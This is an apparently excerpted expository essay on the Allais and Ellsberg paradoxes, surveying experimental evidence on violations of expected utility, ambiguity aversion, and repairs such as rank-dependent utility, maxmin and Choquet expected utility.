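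| Common-ratio choices | 39 | 143 | 14,909 | 85 (59%) | 43 (30%) | 15 (10%) |

A design counts as showing the usual pattern if significantly more people violate the theory in Allais's direction than in the opposite direction (B and C), so it can count even if violations are rare. In Huck and Müller's laboratory experiment with small sums, only 4 of 79 people violated the theory when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 when it was real. They still found significantly more violations in Allais's direction than in the opposite direction.

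Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding" in an earlier draft of the Allais study, which covered 83 experiments from 30 articles. The paradox tends to appear when the sums are large and hypothetical. When John Conlisk asked 236 students about hypothetical millions, 44% chose A and D and 7% chose B and C, but he found almost no violations in a pilot experiment with small real payments. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky used prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, and 59% of their 75 subjects chose the Allais pattern while none chose the reverse. It is also more common when experimenters present each lottery as a plain list of probabilities than when they split it into stages.

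The reverse pattern tends to appear when experimenters change one feature of Allais's numbers. Moving from A to B shifts 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, and Allais gave 10 of them to the top prize and only 1 to nothing. C and D therefore offer an 11% and a 10% chance of winning, which are easy to treat as equal. Three teams split the shifted probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, and all three found more people choosing B and C than A and D.

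Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the ratio itself had the strongest influence on the common-ratio effect. Lowering it from the typical 0.25 to the 0.01 that Allais used raises the estimated chance of the usual pattern by about 13 percentage points. Describing the lotteries as simple lists of probabilities, rather than in stages, raises that chance by about 21 points. Larger real payments make the pattern less common.

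Some of this evidence doesn't count against Allais, because he was writing about a guaranteed fortune, and a prudent person can care about being sure of a fortune without caring about being sure of $5. The effect of splitting lotteries into stages supports Savage more, since people violate independence less when they can see what the options share. Allais could reply that this presentation hides the fact that A is certain. The reverse pattern, turning down A and then choosing C, is awkward for both men. It violates expected utility theory just as much as the usual pattern does, and a love of certainty can't explain it.

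### Preferences or noise

People often choose differently when they face the same lotteries twice, and this alone can produce a common-ratio effect. Suppose that everyone maximizes expected utility, with u(3,000) = 9 and u(4,000) = 10. The sure $3,000 is worth 9 and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 8, a difference of 1. Dividing both chances by four reduces these values to 2.25 and 2, a difference of 0.25. Add a random error to each comparison, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of people will take the sure $3,000, but about 60% will take the 25% chance of $3,000, because the error is more likely to outweigh the smaller difference. If the errors are independent, about 34% will show the usual pattern, choosing the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second, and about 10% will show the reverse. An experimenter would conclude that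 people violate independence, even though all of their preferences satisfy it.

To get around this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people online to name sums of money instead of choosing. In a task of this kind, you might first name the certain sum that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the sum that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory implies that the two sums should be equal. Someone who attaches extra value to certainty will name a smaller sum in the first task. If errors push the answers up as often as down, they shouldn't create a difference between the two sums where none exists. The study found no systematic common-ratio preference.

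Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose someone's utility for money is its square root, and she is valuing an 80% chance of $100. That lottery has utility 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she should name $64 in both tasks. But suppose she misjudges the lottery's utility by half a unit, up or down with equal chance. In the first task she then names $56.25 or $72.25, the sums with utility 7.5 and 8.5, for an average of $64.25. In the second task, the scaled-down lottery has utility 2, which she misjudges as 1.5 or 2.5. She needs a sum whose utility is four times as large, 6 or 10, so she names $36 or $100, for an average of $68. The averages differ although she maximizes expected utility apart from the errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with the right errors and a suitably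 curved utility function, an expected-utility maximizer could produce any pair of averages. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with averages and also used a test that counts only which of the two sums is larger. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this test can also fail, for instance if the errors in the two tasks are correlated in certain ways.

They prefer to go back to choices and check whether the majority switches from the smaller prize to the larger one, or the reverse. In the example with the bell curve, 84% take the sure $3,000 and 60% take the 25% chance of $3,000, so the majority stays with the smaller prize, which is consistent with expected utility theory. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the majority did switch: 80% took the sure $3,000, but 65% then took the 20% chance of $4,000. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio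 effect and 7% show the reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, 10% show the effect and 10% show the reverse.

Noise can also mislead the majority test. Suppose that two-thirds of a group prefer the smaller prize in both pairs, and that they never make a mistake in the first pair but choose at random in the second. If the remaining third prefer the larger prize in both pairs and never make mistakes, the share taking the smaller prize falls from two-thirds to one-third. The majority changes sides even though nobody's preferences violate independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that if we allow for errors this favorable to the theory, we will almost never reject it. They simulated 10,000 experiments with people who did violate the theory. The permissive standard detected the violation in 3 of them, and the majority test in 9,727.

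Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, avoid most of these assumptions by having each person choose many times. They gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, 11 times each, for real money, and timed every answer. People take longer to choose between options they find nearly equal, so response times give information about preference. They infer that a person prefers one lottery to another only if, for every time limit, the person chose it within that limit at least as often as the other. They could infer a preference in almost 90% of cases. In the three sets of common-ratio choices, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the risky lottery to the sure sum, but between 52% and 65% preferred it once the chances were scaled down. The difference was smaller in two sets of choices built like Allais's (37% against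 52%, and 34% against 53%) and absent in the third.

These students were choosing between sums like 16 and 21 Swiss francs, so violations aren't confined to large hypothetical sums, and random error doesn't explain them. But how common they are depends on the numbers in the lotteries. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people with 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers. Over much of the rest of the range, there was a modest common-ratio effect, but the pattern from Allais's first example reversed. People also liked a mixture of a sure sum and a risky lottery more than expected utility theory allows. So even the leading sceptics about the common-ratio effect now report average preferences that don't fit the theory, though not always the ones Allais described.

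### Do people change their minds?

Savage changed his answer to the Allais problem after thinking about it, and early defenders of the axioms expected other reasonable people to do the same. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this by giving people explicit arguments for the axiom, but many still violated it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with Savage's arguments and got the same result.

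*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) used a more elaborate design and reached a conclusion more favourable to the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck first showed 110 people, mostly students, several rules for choosing between lotteries, using coloured circles to represent the lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could affect their pay. Some rules were axioms and others were their opposites. Under the opposite of independence, for example, someone who prefers one lottery to another should reverse that preference after mixing both with a third. Participants then chose between actual lotteries picked to provoke violations, with prizes of up to $30. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Participants could change the choices,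 drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

Independence was popular in the abstract, with 83% of students adopting it and 14% adopting its opposite. But three-quarters of those who adopted it went on to violate it at least once. The table gives their responses to the conflicts, along with those of 500 people in an online version that concentrated on independence. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because some people made other changes.)

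| Rule | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
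| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |

Across all the axioms tested in the laboratory, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people regard many of their own violations as mistakes. The support for this conclusion is strong for transitivity but much weaker for independence. In the online version, people changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as they changed them to fit its opposite, a rule that nobody defends. Much of the revision may therefore come from people following whatever rule is on the screen. When Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, they found no good evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes.

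Branch independence gives Savage more support. Under this rule, if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change which lottery you prefer. People who choose A and D break this rule. In over half of the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit it, and nobody dropped it, but there were only 22 conflicts. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports a later experiment with a modified design that included branch independence alongside stochastic dominance, transitivity and consistency. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom in a way that had a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional.

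On Mongin's reading, which he admits is somewhat generous, Allais thought experimenters should first identify rational people on independent grounds and then look at what they choose. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment allows a rough attempt at this, because it also tested whether participants stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People with below-average scores more often sided with independence, changing their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropping the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores were about evenly divided, at 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, and a score on ten puzzles is a limited measure of rationality, but the result is not what you would expect if violations of independence were simply errors that careful thinkers correct.

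### Why counting doesn't settle it

We can conclude little from people's refusal to revise their choices, as the figures for stochastic dominance show. Stochastic dominance is the rule that you should choose one lottery over another if it gives you at least as good a chance of beating any given sum, and sometimes a better one. Hardly anyone disputes the rule, and 90% of the students adopted it, yet they left their violations unchanged in about half of the conflicts. Presumably many were tired or didn't see the problem, and the same could be true of people who stand by their violations of independence. And if people will also revise their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense, agreement with an axiom after reflection isn't strong evidence either.

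A larger experiment wouldn't remove this difficulty, because people can choose A and D for different reasons. One person chooses D because 10% and 11% look about the same. She has overlooked a 1% chance that she took seriously when she turned down B. If someone points this out, she may well agree with Savage that she made an error. Another person has noticed that the 1% is the same in both choices, but thinks it matters more when avoiding it guarantees a prize. He has made no error of arithmetic or attention. Each counts as one violation in the data. When experimenters divide the 11% evenly, which makes the two chances harder to confuse, the reverse pattern appears. This suggests that people like the first are common, so the number of people who choose A and D probably exaggerates the support for Allais's reasons.

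To find out how many people are like the second person, experimenters would have to ask for reasons. A few of Allais's followers did so in the 1970s, and Mongin thinks decision theorists should return to their approach. But even a small number of such people would matter, because the reflection test depends on informed objections that come with a reason. Allais knew the axiom and Savage's case for it, and he could say which feature of A the theory leaves out. He could still be mistaken, if the appeal of certainty is like the illusion of the two unequal lines. Savage thought his table of tickets corrected the mistake, as measuring the lines would. But unlike a measurement, the table settles the question only for people who already agree that a lottery's value depends only on what each ticket pays. Until someone defends that assumption on other grounds, expected utility theory has not passed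 the test.

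## The Ellsberg counterexample and unknown probabilities

In Allais's two choices, people know every probability. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and military analyst, looked for counterexamples where people know only some of the probabilities. Suppose an urn holds three balls. One is red and the other two are each black or yellow, but you don't know how many are black. You draw one ball without looking, and you can bet on its colour.

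| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

You choose between I and II, and then between III and IV. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg used 90 balls in the same proportions and reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. A smaller number prefer II to I and III to IV.

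Bet I has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while the chance for II is zero, one-third or two-thirds, depending on the number of black balls. In the second pair, IV has exactly a two-thirds chance, while the chance for III could be anywhere from one-third to one. Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*, and economists call people who make the common choices *ambiguity averse*.

### Why no probabilities fit

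Suppose that someone with these preferences has a probability for each colour: r for red, b for black and y for yellow. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so she should prefer whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring I to II means that

r > b

and preferring IV to III means that

b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides of the second line gives b > r, which contradicts the first. The contradiction doesn't depend on r being one-third.

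The same choices violate the sure-thing principle. I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and III and IV both pay $100. If the ball is not yellow, III pays the same as I and IV pays the same as II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. People who disagree can reply that the principle misses how a prize for yellow affects ambiguity, since adding it to a bet on black removes the ambiguity but adding it to a bet on red creates some.

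Someone who chooses A and D in Allais's example can agree that each of Savage's 100 tickets has a 1% chance, and object only to how the theory combines those chances with the outcomes. Ellsberg's bets have only two outcomes, so how you weight them doesn't matter. As long as you prefer a larger chance of $100 to a smaller one, no precise probabilities will lead you to choose both I and IV. Ellsberg therefore challenges a claim that Savage derives from his axioms, that a rational person's beliefs can always be expressed as precise probabilities.

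### Who makes these choices

Ellsberg put his problems to some of the leading decision theorists of the time and let them reconsider their answers. He reported some of their responses by name but gave no percentages. Gerard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Savage, who had corrected his own answer to Allais's problem, also violated the axioms and stood by his choice when Ellsberg last asked him.

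The preference is strong enough that many people will accept a slightly lower chance of winning to satisfy it. In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the first urn either way. Many still prefer to bet on red there when only 49 of its balls are red. Drawing a sample of two or four balls from the second urn, half of them red, reduces people's reluctance to bet on it but doesn't remove it. John Chipman had run a similar experiment with broken matches. People could win 25 cents by drawing a match head, either from a box with 50 heads and 50 stems or from a box of unknown contents that had yielded five of each in a sample of ten. Ellsberg thought Chipman's results strongly supported his own.

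Later experiments have generally confirmed the aversion when people stand to win money and the known chance of winning is moderate or high. The aversion also persists after people have the axiom explained to them. Slovic and Tversky's experiment with arguments for the axiom included Ellsberg's problem too, and the result was much the same.

But the aversion to unknown probabilities is weaker when the chance of winning is small, and it can reverse. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in ten colours and you win if you draw a blue one. You might prefer an unknown number of blue balls to exactly ten, since the unknown number could be much higher than ten but not much lower. Some studies also find that most people prefer the ambiguous option when they stand to lose money.

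These reversals also conflict with Savage's theory. Someone who prefers the unknown urn whichever of the ten colours wins would have to give each colour a probability above one-tenth, and the ten probabilities would then add up to more than one. The reversals also count against the idea that people follow one general principle of caution, because someone who always feared the worst would avoid the unknown urn here too.

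Whether the common choices reveal a gap in the theory also depends on why people make them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, reject the view that they are rational responses to ambiguity. In a draft of the paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they suggest that people are misapplying a sensible habit. Suppose an opponent could fill the urn after hearing your bet. If you bet on black (II), he would put in two yellow balls and you would have no chance of winning. If you bet on red or yellow (III), he would put in two black balls and you would have only a one-third chance. I and IV would then be the right choices. In Ellsberg's problem nobody can change the urn in response to your bet, so this reason for choosing I and IV doesn't apply.

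This probably explains some of the choices, just as overlooking a 1% chance explains some of the choices in Allais's problem. It explains Marschak's and Savage's choices less convincingly, because both had time to think about the problem and knew the axioms as well as anyone.

### Must beliefs be precise?

Ellsberg said that ambiguity depends on how much information a person has, and on how reliable and consistent it is. He imagined an American who has never heard of cricket. She would probably follow Savage's axioms when betting on the coin toss that decides which side bats first, but perhaps not if she had to bet heavily on England to win the match. Savage had already written in 1954 that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other he knew of made this idea less vague.

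Some theorists go further and argue that a precise probability can be unreasonable. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste seems to go beyond the evidence. One alternative is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. For the three-ball urn, every function in the set would give red a probability of one-third, and the probability of black would range across the set from zero to two-thirds.

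Defenders of precise beliefs can point out that nothing in the urn problem favours black over yellow, so each should get a probability of one-third. This is more plausible here than in the cube factory case, where treating equal ranges as equally likely gave two different answers. But it doesn't explain away the common choices. Many people who prefer red to black are indifferent between black and yellow, so they may well accept one-third as their best estimate for each and deny only that it should carry the same weight as a count of the balls.

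Ellsberg anticipated the objection that this counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate of the probability of black already allows for the chance that the urn holds no black balls. His imagined bettor replies that she would rely on the estimate for penny bets, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she could lose if it is wrong.

Raiffa raised a cleverer objection in the same issue of the journal. Suppose you can choose between two plans, each of which depends on a fair coin toss.

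| | Heads | Tails | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | Bet I | Bet IV | ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½ |
| Second plan | Bet II | Bet III | ½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ |

If you prefer I to II and IV to III, the first plan gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands. Yet both plans have a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Raiffa concluded that you have no good reason for the original preferences.

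The weak point is the step from preferring each bet to preferring the plan. It assumes that you can judge what happens on heads without considering what happens on tails, and an ambiguity-averse person denies this. For her, II and III are each ambiguous alone, but the ambiguity cancels out when a coin decides between them, because more black balls make II better and III worse. So Raiffa's argument, like Savage's table of tickets, persuades people who already accept something like the sure-thing principle. Still, it shows ambiguity-averse people something surprising about their preferences, and some of them might change their minds.

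The case for imprecise beliefs is stronger where no such symmetry is available. In *What were you thinking?*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) describe a fund manager with three investments whose returns depend on the long-run effects of global warming. One pays 1 in the first of two scenarios and nothing in the second, another pays the reverse, and the third pays 0.4 in both. If she gives the first scenario probability p, the risky investments have expected returns of p and 1 − p. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so the safe investment can't be the best. But she may be unable to defend any single probability to her clients. If she allows anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges each investment by its lowest expected return, the risky ones are worth only 0.3 each, and she should choose the safe one.

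Even without precise probabilities, she can't justify every valuation. If she valued each risky investment at 0.6, no set of probabilities would support her under this rule, because owning both pays exactly 1 in either scenario and she would be valuing them at 1.2 in total. Gilboa and Samuelson prove a general version of this test, which a critic can use to identify exactly which sets of valuations are indefensible.

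Even if the evidence doesn't support precise beliefs, it doesn't follow that people should avoid ambiguity. Choosing with a set of probabilities requires a decision rule, and theorists have proposed many. Under one rule the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility according to at least one probability function in the set. This rule permits the common choices in Ellsberg's problem, but it also permits the opposite ones. The argument from evidence is therefore a good case against requiring precise beliefs, but defending the preference for I and IV also requires an argument for caution.

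### Refusing information and abandoning plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this kind of caution looks reasonable only until people have to make more than one decision. They accept a test of rationality much like the reflection test, and describe implications of ambiguity aversion that they think would embarrass an ambiguity-averse person.

In what economists call maxmin models, a bettor judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Suppose such a bettor will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is red or black, she wins only if she has named that colour. If she has to name a colour before learning anything about the ball, she is choosing between III and IV, and she names black because IV guarantees her a two-thirds chance of winning.

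Now suppose that someone first tells her whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, her possible chances depend on the urn as follows.

| Black balls in the urn | Chance of red | Chance of black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

Red now has the better worst case, so she names red. In effect she has taken bet III, which she ranked below IV at the start. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information and would even pay a little not to hear it.

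If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she can lose money for nothing. Suppose she can either take bet III outright or pay $1 to name her colour after learning whether the ball is yellow. She pays the dollar, intending to name black, but then names red. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up $1 worse off than if she had taken III.

She could avoid both problems by sticking to her plan and naming black, but then her choice depends on things that no longer matter. Suppose the prize is $10, she values money at face value, and she has to pay in advance if she wants yellow to win as well. If this costs $3, she pays, because bet IV is worth at least $6.67, which leaves her with at least $3.67, while betting on red alone is worth $3.33. She then plans to name black. If it costs $4, she doesn't pay, and plans to name red. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same decision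 in both cases, yet she names different colours depending on whether she has already paid. Economics teachers warn students against letting such *sunk costs* influence their decisions.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect a familiar trade-off. A theory of choice can fully achieve any two of the following aims, but not all three: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making decisions depend only on what can still happen, and having people carry out the plans they made. The sure-thing principle allows Savage's theory to achieve the last two, so anyone who gives up the principle has to compromise somewhere. Siniscalchi agrees that the bettor who wastes $1 is irrational. He also has misgivings about letting sunk costs matter, but says that a theorist who accepts this is choosing one compromise over another.

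Siniscalchi disagrees most about information. He argues that the bettor who refuses to hear whether the ball is yellow wants to avoid a later choice that she now thinks is bad, like a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes, and doesn't dislike the information itself. If she could bind herself to name black, she wouldn't mind hearing it, since a person who can commit to a plan can commit to ignoring what she learns. He illustrates this with a variation in which information is useful. Without it, she has to choose between betting on red or yellow and betting on black alone, so the best chance of winning she can guarantee is one-third. With it, she could follow a plan that wins on black or yellow, guaranteeing a two-thirds chance. But she knows that she would switch to red if she learned that the ball wasn't yellow, so the information is worth nothing to her, though it would be valuable if she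 could trust herself to follow the plan.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the comparison with smoking. They say that a smoker can't reason his craving away, but the bettor's rule for handling ambiguity is only a way of thinking, which she can drop if she dislikes its consequences. Siniscalchi answers that she has already had the chance to drop it, and that if she has thought about the consequences and kept her preferences, a critic who objects that her plans are inconsistent is only expressing a personal taste.

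That answer shows that ambiguity aversion can be part of a coherent way of choosing, but not that people would keep their preferences after seeing the table above. The violators Ellsberg described had considered a conflict with the axioms in a single round of bets, and he said he saw no obvious reason to think their behaviour would lead to worse outcomes in the long run. Al-Najjar and Weinstein supply a possible reason, which the reflection test should include. Their objection may also apply less widely than they intended. The working paper *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of their main arguments don't apply to several of the newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples aren't the best way to see why a reasonable person might respond to ambiguity.

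### One missing concept or two

A person can make either Allais's or Ellsberg's choices without making the other's. Ellsberg proposed ranking options by a weighted average of two numbers: expected utility on one's best estimate of the probabilities, and the lowest expected utility that seems reasonably possible. The first number gets more weight the more confident a person is in the estimate. Under this rule, someone who knows the probabilities has full confidence and maximizes expected utility, so she can't choose both A and D. Someone who attaches special value to certainty can choose A and D, but if she has a precise probability for each colour, she can't prefer both I to II and IV to III.

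Ellsberg hadn't read Allais's article when he wrote his own. After studying it, he began to doubt Savage's axioms even for known probabilities. But the more general formula in his 1962 doctoral thesis still ruled out Allais's choices, because it too reduced to expected utility whenever the probabilities were known.

The two counterexamples can arguably be treated as one. In both, how people value an outcome in one state depends on the outcomes in the others. In Allais's example, a small chance of winning nothing matters more when the prize would otherwise be certain, and in Ellsberg's, a prize for drawing yellow matters more when black also wins, because the chance of winning is then known.

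A single theory allows both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Stefánsson and Bradley let people care about chances as well as outcomes, so a half chance of $100 need not be worth half as much as $100. This accounts for Allais's choices. It also allows Ellsberg's, because a person can assign a precise probability to each possible number of black balls in the urn and still prefer a known one-third chance of winning to a bet whose chance might be zero, one-third or two-thirds.

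But one formula can describe two phenomena even if they have different sources. People who chose A can say that it guaranteed a fortune, which would still be a reason if they knew everything about the lottery. People who preferred I can say that they didn't know how many balls were black, but that reason disappears once someone opens the urn and counts. Expected utility theory seems to lack two concepts, one for how outcomes in different states affect each other's importance and another for how well the evidence supports a probability. The second is harder to dismiss as a quirk of taste, since Savage said that his own theory couldn't express it.

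## Rank-dependent utility and other repairs

People may make Allais's choices because a 1% chance of nothing matters more to them when they would otherwise be sure of a fortune. If so, an obvious repair is to multiply each outcome's utility by something other than the outcome's probability. Psychologists were the first to try this, but their version had a serious flaw.

### Why simple weighting fails

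Under simple weighting, a person gives each outcome a weight w(p) that depends only on its probability p, multiplies each outcome's utility by its weight and adds up the products. Let w(p) be p squared, and let her utility be the number of dollars she receives. A certain $100 is worth 100 to her. An even chance of $100 and $101 is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, so she would take the certain $100, although the lottery can't pay less and may pay more.

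A weighting curve that exaggerates small probabilities produces the opposite mistake. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and 99 separate 1% chances of prizes within a tenth of a cent of $1. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, each 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, so the 99 weights add up to about 5.5. The lottery then has the same value as receiving $6.90 for certain, almost seven times its top prize.

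Both valuations violate stochastic dominance because when one outcome splits into several nearly identical ones, their total weight jumps, though the lottery has hardly changed. Peter Fishburn discovered the problem in 1978, and psychologists then gave up this kind of weighting, as Wakker (2023) recounts in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* of 1979 had the same flaw, which they handled by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before weighing the rest. According to Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, most economists find this fix unsatisfactory and rarely use it. Like Delta's clauses about polyhedra, the fix excludes the counterexamples but keeps the formula that produces them.

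### Quiggin's repair

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed weighting the chance of getting *at least* a given outcome. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + r(q₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds each further gain in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Economists call this family of models *rank-dependent utility* because an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes.

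With r(p) = p², the even chance of $100 and $101 is now worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25, which is more than the certain $100, as it should be. More generally, a dominating lottery gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level, so its weight on each improvement is at least as large. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Quiggin proved that, under mild assumptions, no other way of weighting probabilities avoids violations of dominance.

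The same function also allows Allais's choices. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million francs be 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of 500, 89% of 100, 1% of nothing | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 100 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 500 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

She chooses A and D. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B and D, since B's expected utility is 1.09. The function r changes only the first choice, and for Allais's reason. Lowering the chance of a fortune from 100% to 99% reduces the gamble's value to her by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces it by only 0.0021. In both choices, the 10% chance of getting 500 instead of 100 adds 0.01, which is more than the second loss but less than the first.

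Someone with r(p) = p² values a lottery at the average utility of the *worse* of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level of utility is the square of the chance that one does.

Rank-dependent utility keeps Savage's sure-thing principle only among acts that rank the states in the same order. Savage's table of tickets doesn't meet this condition, because ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12–100 under B and more than them under C. Changing the shared prize on tickets 12–100 therefore changes which tickets pay the least. Like Seidel's repair of Cauchy's theorem, the added condition explains why the original principle seemed right and where it fails. It also predicts that independence holds whenever the ranking stays the same.

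### Repairs for unknown probabilities

Quiggin's formula needs a probability for every outcome, so by itself it can't help with Ellsberg's urn. In *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, an act's value is its lowest expected utility across a set of probability functions. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the bets on the three-ball urn have the following values.

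| Bet | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I: red | always one red ball | ⅓ |
| II: black | no black balls | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | two black balls | ⅓ |
| IV: black or yellow | always two such balls | ⅔ |

The rule therefore recommends the common choices, I over II and IV over III. Considering only the worst case may seem too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant that averages the worst and best cases, with weight *a* on the best. Bet II is then worth ⅔*a* and bet III ⅓ + ⅔*a*, so a person makes the common choices if *a* is below one-half and the opposite choices if it is above.

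Using a set of probabilities also makes it easier to pass Gilboa and Samuelson's test for indefensible valuations. In the test, a critic looks for a combination of investments that a fund manager values at more than it would pay in any scenario. The critic may sell short any number of the investments if the manager claims a single probability function, but only one if she uses maxmin.

Schmeidler's other model, *Choquet expected utility*, assigns each event one number but doesn't require the numbers to add up like probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example for the urn, red has a weight of ⅓, black and yellow have ⅑ each, "black or yellow" has ⅔, and "red or yellow" has 4/9. The separate weights for black and yellow add up to 2/9, and the gap between that and ⅔ reflects how little the person knows about the mix. To value an act, she uses Quiggin's formula, replacing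 r(qᵢ) with the weight of the event "I get xᵢ or better". The four bets are worth ⅓, ⅑, 4/9 and ⅔, so the model again predicts the common choices.

Choquet expected utility includes Quiggin's model as the special case in which an event's weight is r applied to its probability. It also gives the maxmin values for these bets if each event's weight is its lowest possible probability. Wakker points out that Quiggin and Schmeidler arrived at rank dependence independently. Schmeidler's first version dates from 1982, the year of Quiggin's article, and he was thinking about missing information rather than the Allais paradox.

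The economist Uzi Segal connected the two problems in another way in 1987. He treated an ambiguous bet as a lottery over lotteries: first chance settles the contents of the urn, and then someone draws a ball. Suppose 0, 1 and 2 black balls are equally likely, and apply r(p) = p² at each stage. Bet II gives a 0, ⅓ or ⅔ chance of winning, and these chances are worth 0, ⅑ and 4/9. Ranking them and applying r again gives

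4/9 × ⅑ + ⅑ × (4/9 − ⅑) = 7/81

Bet I is worth ⅑, or 9/81, so she prefers it. The same calculation gives 26/81 for bet III and 36/81 for bet IV. The function that produced Allais's choices therefore produces Ellsberg's too, without any new assumption about ambiguity. But this explanation requires giving up the equivalence between a lottery over lotteries and a simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem relies on.

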